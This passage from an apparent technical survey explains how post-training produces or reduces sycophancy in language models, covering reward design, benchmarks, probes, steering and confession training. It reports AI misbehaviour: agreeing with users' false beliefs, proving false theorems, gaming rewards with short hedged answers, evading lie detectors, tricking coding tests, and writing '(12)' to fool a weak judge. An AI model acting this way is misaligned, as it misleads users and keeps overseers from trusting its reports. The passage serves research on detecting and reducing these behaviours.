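Preference training raised the programming score by 9 points, although its prompts included no competitive programming. Wang and colleagues attribute this gain to shorter, less repetitive answers, which leave more room to reason within a fixed length limit. They also removed mathematics prompts from this stage because they trusted the reward model less than a verifier on mathematics. In an early experiment, leaving those prompts in lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%.

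Instruction following fell the most, by 13.6 points, after the preference stage. The reward model gave higher scores for qualities that people like, even when they conflicted with exact constraints such as a word limit. The next stage more than reversed this drop but lowered the ArenaHard score by 2.9 points. For this model, that stage used a gated reward, which was 0 if an answer broke a constraint and 1 plus a preference bonus between 0 and 1 if it met them all.

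Later stages otherwise did little damage to what the model had already learned. Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning resists forgetting because the policy trains on its own answers, so useful old behaviour keeps appearing and earning reward. They expect forgetting mainly when similar prompts receive conflicting rewards, and they kept the prompts for different stages as distinct as they could.

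The same resistance could preserve bad habits. If the preference stage taught a model to agree with mistaken users, later training on competition mathematics might not remove the habit, because the prompts are very different. ArenaHard scores don't show whether this happened, since a sycophantic model can still score high on judged quality.

### Nemotron-Cascade 2: a new order and several teachers

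*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moved instruction-following training ahead of preference training, an order that Wang and colleagues had tried and found much worse. Yang and colleagues explain that better fine-tuning data and harder tasks had changed how the model responded to training, so no order is best for every model. They chose this order because instruction-following training could damage judged quality, while their new preference training had almost no effect on instruction following.

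The preference stage had also changed. Its scorer was a generative reward model, which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before it scores them. It compared all 120 pairs of the 16 answers to each prompt. The stage lasted about 30 steps, down from about 800 in the earlier recipe, and added a KL penalty. The score on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows unfamiliar constraints, was 83.1% after the instruction stage and 82.9% in the finished model.

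Between the early stages and preference training, Yang and colleagues added a step to recover lost skills. They took three saved versions of the model as teachers, for mathematics, preferences and a group of other tasks. The student wrote an answer, and each token received the advantage

ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

On-policy distillation gives each token its own signal instead of scoring the whole answer once. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the student gives it 30%, the advantage is 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. In 52 steps, this method raised the student's score on ArenaHard's hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5. Ordinary preference training reached 80.7 after 160 steps.

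The mathematics teacher was the version from before any reinforcement learning, which was already strong at mathematics. A developer can therefore restore a skill without rerunning the stage that taught it. But the student also learns its teachers' faults. If the preference teacher tends to agree with users' false beliefs, distillation on similar prompts will pass that tendency to the student.

### Other recipes from 2026

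Developers have not settled on one arrangement. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage that covers mathematics, code, safety and chat. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes several stages that jointly train instruction following, human preferences, tool use and safety under a shared reward framework.

DeepSeek has moved away from mixed reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training more than ten specialists and distilling them into one student model by minimising a weighted sum of the KL divergences between the student and each specialist. The report says this largely avoids the performance loss common in mixed training.

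DeepSeek also stopped using conventional reward models, which return only a number. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself grades answers against written criteria, and training improves both its grading and its answering. This needs few human annotations, but the policy may have the same misconceptions when it grades as when it answers, and would then approve its own false statements.

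Some developers get their preference signal from an existing reward model. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an open one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and requires no new human labels. Any bias towards agreeing with users in that model's scores then carries over into the new policy's training. *One Bias After Another* found such a bias in an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, which often switched to a wrong answer once the user suggested it.

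*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning without a preference reward. Every training prompt had a programmatic check, so the developers saw no reason to add a reward model whose noise might dominate. This suits a model with a narrow set of tasks, but a general assistant would still need some way to learn from requests that no program can check.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

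Benchmark scores can stay good while a model becomes more sycophantic. This happened with the GPT-4o update described earlier, even though OpenAI considered correctness when choosing rewards, along with factors such as helpfulness, safety, compliance with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers.

Each change in the update, including the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had looked beneficial when tested individually. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Adding a term to a summed reward can weaken the influence of the existing terms even if their weights stay the same, but OpenAI did not publish its formula.

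The checks before release failed in different ways:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.
- The small trial, in which users seemed to like the new model, could hardly expose a problem that consisted of pleasing users too much.
- Expert testers were not specifically asked to look for sycophancy. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

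OpenAI had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' unease, and it launched the model. It now calls that the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

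OpenAI published this explanation on 2 May, four days after the rollback began, and called its diagnosis an "early assessment". It did not report retraining the model with one change removed at a time. The account is therefore good evidence that the release checks missed sycophancy, but weaker evidence about how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. It also suggests that a correctness reward somewhere in training is not enough to keep a model from agreeing too readily.

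### Testing for mistaken users and correct ones

The simplest test adds a wrong suggestion to the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and compares the model's answer with the one it gives without the suggestion. In a second kind of test, the user objects after the model has answered. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which one such objection made chat models drop a correct answer on 10 to 80% of questions, depending on the model and the wording.

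Repeating the objection overturns more answers. If each objection had an independent 10% chance of success, the model would abandon 41% of its correct answers within five turns and 93% within 25. Real objections aren't independent, since a model that has kept its answer four times may be more likely to keep it again. Even so, a test with only one objection can overstate how reliable a model would be in a long argument.

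These tests need a matching condition in which the user is right, because otherwise a model that always ignores the user gets a perfect score. For example, if a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, the user then proposes a wrong answer to each of those 80 and the right answer to each of the other 20.

| Hypothetical model | Correct answers dropped | Right corrections accepted | Correct after the exchange |
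|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0% | 0% | 80 |
| Usually tells good corrections from bad | 10% | 75% | 87 |
| Gives way easily | 40% | 95% | 67 |

The model that never changes its position has the best resistance score, but the second one is more useful. The difference also matters for current models. In the experiments by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad described earlier, Claude Opus 5 rarely adopted a user's position, but it also rarely adopted one from a source described as trustworthy.

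### Certainty and deference

Training on correctness could make a model change its answers less often without making it any less deferential, because it could simply make the model more certain. Yao and colleagues separate the two. They measure how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one before the suggestion, and how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

lead = ln(probability of own answer) − ln(probability of suggested answer)

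push = lead before the suggestion − lead after it

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% to its own answer and 10% to the suggested one, a lead of 1.95 in log probability. After the suggestion, the probabilities are 50% and 30%. The suggestion has reduced the lead by 1.44, to 0.51, but the model's answer stays the same. A second model that started at 45% and 25%, a lead of 0.59, would change its answer after the same reduction. Counting only changed answers would make the first model look more resistant, although the suggestion moved both equally.

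Yao and colleagues applied this to 13 openly available checkpoints from five model families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each question in four multiple-choice datasets, the user or another source suggested either the right answer or a wrong one. The two kinds of test gave different results.

Every base model (one with no post-training) already deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim influenced it more than an unreliable person's. Later training changed the strength of this effect and made the models more certain, but the ranking of sources stayed the same. This form of deference therefore can't originate in preference training.

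Models mostly began to give in to users' objections after post-training. When the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint dropped correct answers more often than its base model did, even at the same level of certainty. If the user named an alternative, most post-trained models dropped high-certainty answers almost as often as low-certainty ones. If they had been treating the objection as evidence, they should have kept more of the high-certainty answers.

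Some of the post-trained checkpoints had only supervised fine-tuning, so a model can acquire this habit before preference optimisation. Another checkpoint, the finished Tülu 3, still had the habit after preference training followed by RLVR. But Tülu 3's verifiable prompts mainly covered solving problems and following constraints, so the model got little practice at defending an answer in conversation.

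Other studies disagree about where sycophancy comes from. Yao and colleagues cite one in which small base models abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged without a supporting argument, and another in which the tendency to give way grew mainly during preference training. The results probably conflict partly because researchers test base models in conversation in different ways.

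### False theorems

Correctness training should protect a model best in mathematics. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested this by asking models to prove false statements. The statements came from 2025 competition problems, which GPT-5 mini altered and a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then checked and refined. For example, a problem that asked for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root was changed to ask for a proof that it has none.

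The benchmark has 504 such problems. An answer counts as sycophantic if it misses the flaw and offers a proof of the false statement. GPT-5 mini classified each answer by majority vote over three calls, and these classifications matched human labels 95% of the time in a validation test. The table gives results for six of the ten models. The middle columns cover only proof problems and split them by whether the model could solve the original version.

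| Model | Sycophantic, all problems | Sycophantic, original solved | Sycophantic, original not solved | Original problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 21.5% | 47.7% | 58.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.7% | 42.4% | 43.2% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5% | 33.3% | 56.4% | 48.2% |
| Grok 4 | 43.4% | 41.0% | 45.6% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1% | 55.6% | 83.5% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 70.9% | 48.4% |

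All ten models ran with their maximum reasoning budget. Those that solved more of the original problems tended to be less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.62. These scores are from October 2025, and newer models that are better at mathematics probably do better on this test too.

Ability is only part of the explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 solved almost the same share of the original problems, but DeepSeek-V3.1 was nearly twice as likely to "prove" a false statement. When Petrov and colleagues told it to check the statement first, its sycophancy rate fell by 34.1 points, so it could detect many of these flaws but didn't check for them unless asked. Much of the improvement came from answers that solved the correct problem without telling the user about the mistake, which is less helpful than pointing it out.

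The way developers choose problems for verifier training may explain this. When a policy is trained to produce a final answer, the question is normally sound, and the policy gets no reward for disputing it. Wang and colleagues, for example, removed proofs from their mathematics data because they are hard to verify, and true-or-false questions because they are easy to guess. Most of the models in BrokenMath were indeed more sycophantic on proofs than on final-answer problems of similar difficulty, although Grok 4 and both DeepSeek models showed the reverse.

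Some of these failures are ordinary errors by the definition used here. The benchmark doesn't include a neutral question about whether the altered statement is true, so it can't show how often the request for a proof caused the mistake. The original problems partly check for excessive scepticism, because a model that rejected every statement would never be sycophantic but would solve none of them.

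Other remedies helped less than the instruction to check. Petrov and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on about 13,000 examples, 90% of which involved false statements. Its sycophancy rate fell from 55.6% to 51.0%, and the share of original problems it solved rose by about 4.5 points. The rate fell by 12.5 points when the same model repeatedly verified and revised its answers, without extra training.

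### Does correctness training carry over to unchecked questions?

Even a small carry-over between prompts could matter a great deal. The earlier example of agreement with false beliefs treated every prompt separately, so a correctness reward of 1 changed nothing on prompts without a verifier. Now suppose a fraction of the verifier's effect on the log-odds of agreement also reaches those prompts.

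| Share of the effect that carries over | Agreement on unchecked prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| A quarter | 35% |
| Half | 13% |
| All | 1.3% |

The table assumes that the checked prompts contain false beliefs, so the verifier rewards the model for contradicting the user. Competition problems usually contain no user opinion. They can teach a model to find the right answer, which helps when a user is wrong about something the model would otherwise also get wrong, but they give it no direct practice at keeping that answer when a user objects. Ordinary mathematics training may therefore carry over only a little, and the results from Tülu 3 and BrokenMath are consistent with that.

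To settle the question, a researcher could train three copies of one model with the same number of updates, one with verifiers only, one with preferences only and one with both. The researcher would then test all three with users who are right and users who are wrong, on checkable questions and on others such as medical or personal advice. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

The closest evidence comes from experiments with a different purpose. In one experiment by Peng and colleagues, adding factual checks to preference scores raised a model's TruthfulQA score. However, that benchmark has no users who insist on its misconceptions, and the training requests were themselves checked for factual accuracy. The published stages of DeepSeek-R1 and the two Nemotron-Cascade recipes don't isolate the effect of any one change, because each stage changes the prompts, the reward and the starting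 model at once.

A useful version of the experiment would add a fourth copy of the model, trained with verifiers on problems where a simulated user suggests an answer that is right half the time. If this copy became better at handling mistaken users on questions no verifier checks, and the copy trained on plain problems did not, developers would know that practice at disagreement matters more than the number of problems a verifier can check. Some suggestions must be correct, because a model trained only on wrong ones could earn full reward by rejecting every suggestion.

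## Separate labels, reward scores and policies for truth and approval

When no verifier covers a question, a preference score for an answer depends on both whether the rater believed it and whether the rater liked it. Sending each prompt to a single scorer therefore doesn't separate truth from approval on these questions. Developers can try to keep the two judgments separate in the labels, and sometimes also in the reward scores and the policy itself. Developers must eventually combine the signals, and the later they do, the more they can change without retraining.

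### Two questions for each rater

A developer could ask raters separately whether an answer is accurate and how much they like it. This helps when raters notice an error but like the answer anyway, because they would mark it as inaccurate and the developer would get a reliable correctness label as well as a record of their taste. If raters miss the error, they would mark the answer as accurate, and both ratings would reflect the same mistake.

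Hosking and colleagues found that raters also let their approval of an answer affect their judgment of its accuracy. An accuracy label from raters is therefore partly an approval label, and a gate that relied on it would rank some fluent but wrong answers above correct ones.

### Turning comments into yes-or-no labels

Written comments contain reasons that a choice between two answers leaves out. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used such comments to build RLBFF (Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback). They started with about 40,800 prompts, each with two answers and up to three human comments per answer. A language model converted every comment into principles marked yes or no, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no", and cited the passage that supported each one.

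The researchers kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had raised a similar one, which cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Three volunteers then checked 126 samples, and their majority verdict matched the extracted label in 88.9% of them.

This filter removes one person's odd opinions but doesn't catch an error that every annotator misses. If three annotators each have an independent 30% chance of spotting an error, all three miss it 34% of the time, and they may then agree that the answer is accurate.

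The resulting reward model takes a prompt, an answer and one principle, and estimates the probability that the answer satisfies the principle. Its score is

reward = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

A probability of 80% gives 1.39, and 50% gives zero. A developer can switch to another principle without retraining the model. The table compares it with a Bradley–Terry model fitted to preferences over the same prompts and answers. For the middle column, the researchers chose a principle to suit each part of the benchmark.

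| Test | Bradley–Terry | RLBFF, chosen principle | RLBFF, always accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 78.5 | 83.6 | 81.9 |
| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 89.2 | 85.5 | 85.3 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 64.2 | 80.5 | 79.6 |
| JudgeBench | 68.9 | 76.3 | 70.9 |
| PrincipleBench, overall | 89.5 | 91.6 | – |
| PrincipleBench, accuracy | 91.5 | 89.4 | – |

The hard pairs in RM-Bench match a plain correct answer with a more elaborately presented wrong one, and the easy pairs do the reverse. The Bradley–Terry model scored 25 points lower on the hard pairs than on the easy ones, while the RLBFF model scored 5 points lower. Naming the criterion made style matter much less, which helps when raters reward fluent errors.

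The accuracy results are less encouraging. On the accuracy questions in PrincipleBench, Wang and colleagues' test of whether a reward model follows a given principle, the ordinary preference model did slightly better. The published percentages are consistent with a category of 94 pairs, so the difference is only two pairs. The result provides no evidence that asking about accuracy uncovered errors that overall preferences had missed. However, the test was unlikely to reveal such errors, because it includes only labels on which all three annotators agreed.

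Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B with a version of the reward model that reasons before it judges. Each training prompt came with one principle, but all the principles updated the same policy, so the policy did not keep them separate. The score on Arena Hard v2, a test of judged quality, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the Bradley–Terry model. The comparison favours RLBFF because only its scorer could reason first. The main results include no test of sycophancy.

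### A floor on correctness

Keeping correctness and approval as separate scores simplifies the four-answer example. The correct, fluent answer scores 1 for correctness and 0.8 for approval, and the wrong, fluent one scores 0 and 0.9. The developer can rule out the two plain answers, because the correct, fluent answer scores at least as high as either of them on both measures. The developer then has to decide whether an extra 0.1 of approval justifies a wrong answer. With a weighted sum, the developer makes that decision implicitly by choosing the weights.

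One way to choose the weight on correctness, λ, is to set a minimum average correctness and maximise approval subject to it. The training program can add λ × correctness to the approval reward, raising λ while average correctness is below the minimum and lowering it when it is above. With β at 0.2, as before, a minimum of 95% requires a λ of 0.67 in the four-answer example, and 1.09 if the policy can choose only between the correct, plain answer and the wrong, fluent one. A fixed λ would give different average correctness in these two cases. The minimal penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived is a constraint of this kind, which keeps the model's rate of agreement from exceeding the starting model's.

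A floor on average correctness, like a single penalty shared by all prompts, can hide the failures that matter here. If 5% of prompts contain a false belief, a policy could endorse every one of those beliefs and still meet a 95% floor by answering all the other prompts correctly.

The floor can also be set too high. If the policy can answer only 80% of the questions correctly and the floor is above that, λ keeps rising and approval loses nearly all its influence. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes constrained training as often unstable and hard to optimise. Nobody seems to have published a test of a correctness floor against human approval.

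### Subtracting a sycophancy score

A reward model's internal activity may contain information about sycophancy that its final score doesn't penalise. Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe on that activity to distinguish sycophantic answers from others, using about 400 labelled examples. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward:

new reward = reward − λ × sycophancy score

They set λ so that, across 32 comments on the same poem, the standard deviation of the penalty was typically three-quarters that of the reward. For example, if the rewards had a standard deviation of 2 and the sycophancy scores had a standard deviation of 3, λ would be 0.5.

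When trained only on opinion questions, the probe learned to penalise any agreement, even with a user who says the earth is round. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added questions about whether film reviews were positive or negative, and labelled an answer as sycophantic only if it repeated a user's mistake. The final probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

They used the new reward to choose among a model's comments on poems. With UltraRM, the penalty reversed the trend described earlier, so choosing from more comments made the feedback depend less on whether the user liked the poem. With Starling-RM, another reward model, choosing among comments reduced this dependence even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

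The experiment didn't measure whether the chosen comments were still useful. In the poem examples used to train the probe, the non-sycophantic comments were neutral, so the penalty may partly have favoured bland comments. Best-of-N selection also leaves the policy unchanged, so the policy had no chance to learn to evade the probe.

### Training against a penalty

Evasion is a serious risk once a penalty becomes part of training. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) examines a detector whose score depended heavily on whether a response was true and partly on incidental features. The researchers could write a response by hand that exploited those features. They analysed only one example this way, but a policy in training makes thousands of attempts and gets a reward for each one that works.

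Adding a second sycophancy detector to the reward doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a developer subtracts both a judge's sycophancy rating, which runs from 0 to 1, and a probe's score, measured in standard deviations, from the reward. Lowering the probe's score by one standard deviation raises the reward as much as moving the judge's rating from its worst value to its best. The policy may concentrate on lowering the probe's score while readers still find its answers just as deferential. The developer needs at least one measure of sycophancy that isn't part of the reward.

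Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, divided the reward itself into five parts. For each question they prepared two sets of evidence that supported opposite positions, and recorded the model's answer to each without any pressure from a user. They then added a claim of authority in favour of one position. Separate rewards measured whether the model:

- resisted the pressure
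- followed the evidence
- changed position when the evidence changed
- avoided hedging and agreement with the asserted opinion
- stayed correct on mathematics and physics.

These rewards were measured separately but combined in a weighted sum before each update. Removing one at a time from the training of Llama 3.1 8B had fairly specific effects. Without the pressure reward, measured drift under pressure rose from 0.03 to 0.15, while the other measures hardly changed. Without the penalty for hedging and agreement, the score for those behaviours rose from 0 to 0.29. The same language-comparison model supplied both the rewards and these measures, so an outside test is more convincing.

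On such a test, where users suggest wrong answers, the sycophancy rate fell by about 16 percentage points in each of five models. In Llama 3.1 it fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, a useful reduction, though the model still gave in more than half the time. Sycophancy didn't fall on moral questions or on questions that contained a doubtful assumption.

Without a minimum length, the policy also gamed the reward by drifting towards short, hedged answers, which averaged fewer than 60 tokens by step 400. The answers in each group then scored so similarly that the policy had almost nothing to learn from. Mohsin and colleagues prevented this with supervised training beforehand and a stronger KL penalty.

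Their correctness reward compares the model's answer with the answer it gave without pressure, so a model that was wrong at the start would earn reward for repeating the mistake.

Another proposal uses Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule from survey research that needs neither a probe nor a reference answer. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. Suppose the predictions sampled from a policy are that 60% of its answers will agree with the user, but only 45% do. Agreement then scores ln(0.45/0.60), or −0.29, and disagreement scores ln(0.55/0.40), or +0.32. The rule also adds a separate score for accurate predictions.

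*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, an honest answer receives more reward on average than a sycophantic one if the group is large enough. "Honest" here means consistent with the model's own view, so a model could be rewarded for stating a misconception it holds. The paper acknowledges that the proof doesn't establish that training will make the model honest.

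### Agreement and truth inside the model

A probe can penalise false agreement without penalising true agreement only if the model represents the two differently. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* tests for this using arithmetic and simple facts that the models got right when asked neutrally. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity over examples that showed it and over examples that didn't. The difference between the two averages is the direction for that behaviour. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles.

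In Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with false claims and agreeing with true ones had a similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The early layers seem to represent agreement in general, and later layers seem to separate it by whether the claim is true. The direction for praising the user had a similarity below 0.2 to both agreement directions in every layer.

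The researchers tested whether these directions affect behaviour by adding them to the model's activity as it wrote, a method called steering. Steering Qwen3-30B towards false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by 16.6 points on average across layers, while no other behaviour changed by more than about 1 point on average. Steering against true agreement changed the rate of true agreement by 8.7 points, with a side effect of 0.4 points. Praise was less cleanly separated from other behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, where steering changed it by 38.8 points with a side effect of 7.9 points.

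The method also worked on harder questions about common misconceptions, including ones the model might not have known the answer to. On these harder questions, steering changed false agreement at least 4.5 times as much as it changed any other behaviour.

These results make a selective penalty plausible, but most of the experiments made the model agree with false claims more often. Without steering, it almost never agreed with them on the simple questions, so the researchers could only raise the rate. A developer wants to lower the rate in a model that already agrees with false claims, preferably through training, and keep it low under continued optimisation.

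Models may also differ in how they represent sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. A user either made a false claim, which the assistant corrected, or stated a strong opinion, on which the assistant stayed neutral. The user then objected. A probe trained on the factual cases and tested on the opinion cases ranked a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one 91% of the time in Gemma 3 12B, but only 61% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. Guessing would give 50%.

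Steering gave a similar contrast. The factual and opinion directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. When Baez and colleagues steered Llama with one shared direction, the lowest rates they reached without spoiling the replies were 11% for facts and 14% for opinions. Using two directions with separate strengths lowered these to 9% and 7%. A penalty built from factual examples could therefore leave a model deferential on matters of opinion, and success in one model is weak evidence about another. Baez and colleagues warn that remaining differences between their datasets may explain part of the result.

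### One model with several heads

Objectives can have separate policies as well as separate rewards. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, gave one language model several output layers, or heads. Each head learned from preference pairs for its own objective, and all of them updated the shared model underneath. To generate text, a developer can use one head or a weighted average of the heads' scores for each possible next token. Generating text with two heads took 13% longer than with one.

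The table gives their results on competition mathematics, where a program checked accuracy and a language model, calibrated with human ratings, judged how engaging the explanations were.

| Policy | Accuracy | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.1% | 50.1% |
| One head, all preferences pooled | 72.5% | 71.6% |
| Accuracy head | 73.5% | 86.7% |
| Engagement head | 72.7% | 88.4% |
| Both heads, equal weights | 72.5% | 87.3% |

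Engagement improved greatly, and accuracy did not fall. But the two heads behaved almost the same, so switching between them gives a developer little control. Perhaps most of the learning happened in the shared model, or engaging explanations rarely conflict with correct ones.

Shen and colleagues also trained on pairs where the more helpful answer was the less honest one. When they pooled those pairs under one head, the honesty score, which came from a reward model, fell from 0.30 to 0.07. A separate honesty head scored 0.36, but two older methods, a weighted training objective and averaging the parameters of separately trained models, did nearly as well, at 0.34 and 0.35. Most of the drop came from treating contradictory labels as answers to the same question, and all three forms of separation avoided it.

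A clearer trade-off appeared when a scorer chose each step of a solution from several candidates generated by the unchanged starting model. Choosing for accuracy raised accuracy from 68.5% to 79.9% but lowered engagement from 51.3% to 45.5%. In a tutoring task, it raised accuracy and lowered engagement by 7 points each. With the same accuracy-guided choice, the mathematics model with trained heads reached 80.0% accuracy and 85.5% engagement. So some of the apparent conflict arose because the starting model's policy produced few candidates that were both correct and engaging.

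### PRISM: mixing policies instead of rewards

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, by Liang and colleagues, introduces PRISM, a method that trains a positive policy for each reward and a single negative policy on answers that fail any of them. All the policies share one language model, and a short learned prefix selects the policy to run. For each possible next token, PRISM multiplies the positive policies' scores by adjustable weights, adds them, and subtracts a multiple of the negative policy's score.

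The largest reported gain was on science questions, where PRISM's overall score with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was 62.7, compared with 45.0 for GDPO. Much of the gain came from following the required format. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, 81.3% of PRISM's answers had the right format, compared with 26.3% of GDPO's. Accuracy differed less, at 33.0% for PRISM and 28.4% for GDPO.

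For a Qwen model of the same size, the published lead of 8 points appears to be inflated by an arithmetic error. The three GPQA figures average 47.6, not the reported 58.5, and correcting this reduces the overall lead to 2.6 points. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the lead was 0.6 points, and GPQA accuracy fell from 33.9% before training to 31.9% after.

Adjusting the weights had the intended effect in a tool-calling test, but the effect on correctness was small. Of three settings, the one that gave the correctness policy the largest weight had the highest correctness, 31.5%, compared with 31.1% in the main results. PRISM also balanced helpfulness and harmlessness slightly better than competing methods, as scored by reward models. Liang and colleagues did not test correctness against human approval.

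### Does separation only postpone the trade-off?

A user who states a false belief gets one answer, and it either endorses the belief or doesn't. Critics of separation can argue that keeping two scores or two policies merely delays the choice between truth and approval. PRISM's own mathematics supports them. The derivation starts from a weighted sum of rewards, with an extra penalty for failing any of them, and shows that the best policy for this total is a product of the separate policies, each raised to the power of its weight. With perfect training, mixing the policies would give the same result as adding the rewards. (The equivalence holds for whole answers, and mixing token by token only approximates it.)

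The four-answer example confirms this. Take the final shares under the correctness reward and under the approval reward from the earlier table, multiply the square roots of the two shares for each answer, and rescale the products to add up to 1. The result is correct 92% of the time, exactly as if the policy had trained on half of each reward. Other weights give a range of policies:

| Weight on the correctness policy | Correct answers | Average approval |
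|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 98% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.60 |

The reply to the critics is that a developer who trains on one fixed sum gets only one row of the table, while a developer with two policies can compare every row. Moving the weight from 0 to 0.25 adds 33 points of correctness and lowers approval by 0.07, while moving it from 0.75 to 1 adds less than 2 points and lowers approval by 0.05. The developer can also use a higher weight for medical questions than for fiction, without retraining. This is a substantial advantage if the separate policies differ, but the heads in Shen and colleagues' mathematics experiment were similar.

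However, an adjustable weight preserves accuracy only if the person setting it wants an accurate model. A company that tuned the weight to maximise users' ratings would end up in the top row with a sycophantic model, though it would have a record of how much correctness it had given up. The weight's usefulness also depends on how reliable the accuracy signal is.

A developer could also use separate policies without choosing a weight. The policies' answers should differ most on prompts where truth and approval conflict, so the developer could send those prompts to a search tool or an expert before the model answers. The model could also follow its answer with a confession, a second output graded only for honesty, though the first answer would still involve a trade-off between truth and approval.

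## A second output graded only for honesty

A developer can reward a model for admitting a fault without changing the reward for the faulty answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes trying this with GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to report on that answer in what OpenAI calls a confession. The model lists the instructions and goals, stated or implied, that the answer should have met. It then assesses whether the answer met each one and notes anything it was unsure about.

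A separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy, and training applies that score only to the report. The main answer keeps the reward it earned for correctness, style, helpfulness and safety. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, OpenAI requested confessions in 25% of the training. The model can be honest in the report even if it wasn't in the main answer, whereas keeping separate scores for a single answer still leaves a choice between truth and approval.

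### Why admitting a fault costs nothing

Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief. The grader misses the error and gives the answer a reward of 0.9, but would have given it only 0.2 if it had caught the error. An honest report gets a reward of 0.5 and a denial gets 0.

| Report on the faulty answer | Reward for the answer | Reward for the report | One blended reward for both |
|---|---|---|---|
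| Admits the fault | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Denies the fault | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

With separate rewards, admitting a fault earns the policy 0.5 and loses it nothing. With a blended reward, the grader sees the admission and lowers the answer's score by 0.7, so the policy learns to deny the fault even though the honesty judge in this example is always right.

An honesty reward above 0.7 would reverse that result, but a policy might then earn more by making blatant mistakes and admitting them, because a judge can confirm a blatant fault more easily than it can confirm that an answer has none. So the report's score must not raise the answer's reward either.

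Ordinary training with a verifier can also penalise models for admitting failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with small models that had already learned to admit failed attempts at a number puzzle, then rewarded only correct solutions. An admission follows a failed attempt and shares its below-average reward, so training makes both less likely. All 517 relevant groups of answers showed this effect. When the researchers shielded the admissions from the penalty in three pairs of runs, the admission rate rose by an average of 19 percentage points.

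However, the penalty didn't determine how often the model ended up admitting failure. Across 20 repeated runs, between 26% and 90% of failures ended in an admission, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%. Ten runs continued from the same saved state, differing only in random sampling, ended with admission rates from 11% to 88%, so training had left the behaviour largely unconstrained. Feng and colleagues found that rewarding admissions directly could increase or restore them, but only while the model still sometimes produced them.

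### When honesty is the easiest way to score

A confession can also fool the judge that scores it. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty will still be the easiest way to earn the reward for confessions. In their example, a model can solve a coding problem properly 10% of the time or trick the tests 50% of the time, so cheating earns more. In the confession, if a denial fools the judge half the time, an admission earns more as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. Getting the judge to accept it should be easy when the model can point to the line of code that tricks the tests.

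OpenAI tested the argument by using a weak judge for both outputs. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, which the judge often accepted. As training continued, the judge missed more of these failures in the main answers, but the confessions became more accurate and eventually reported nearly all the cases in which the model had broken the word limits.

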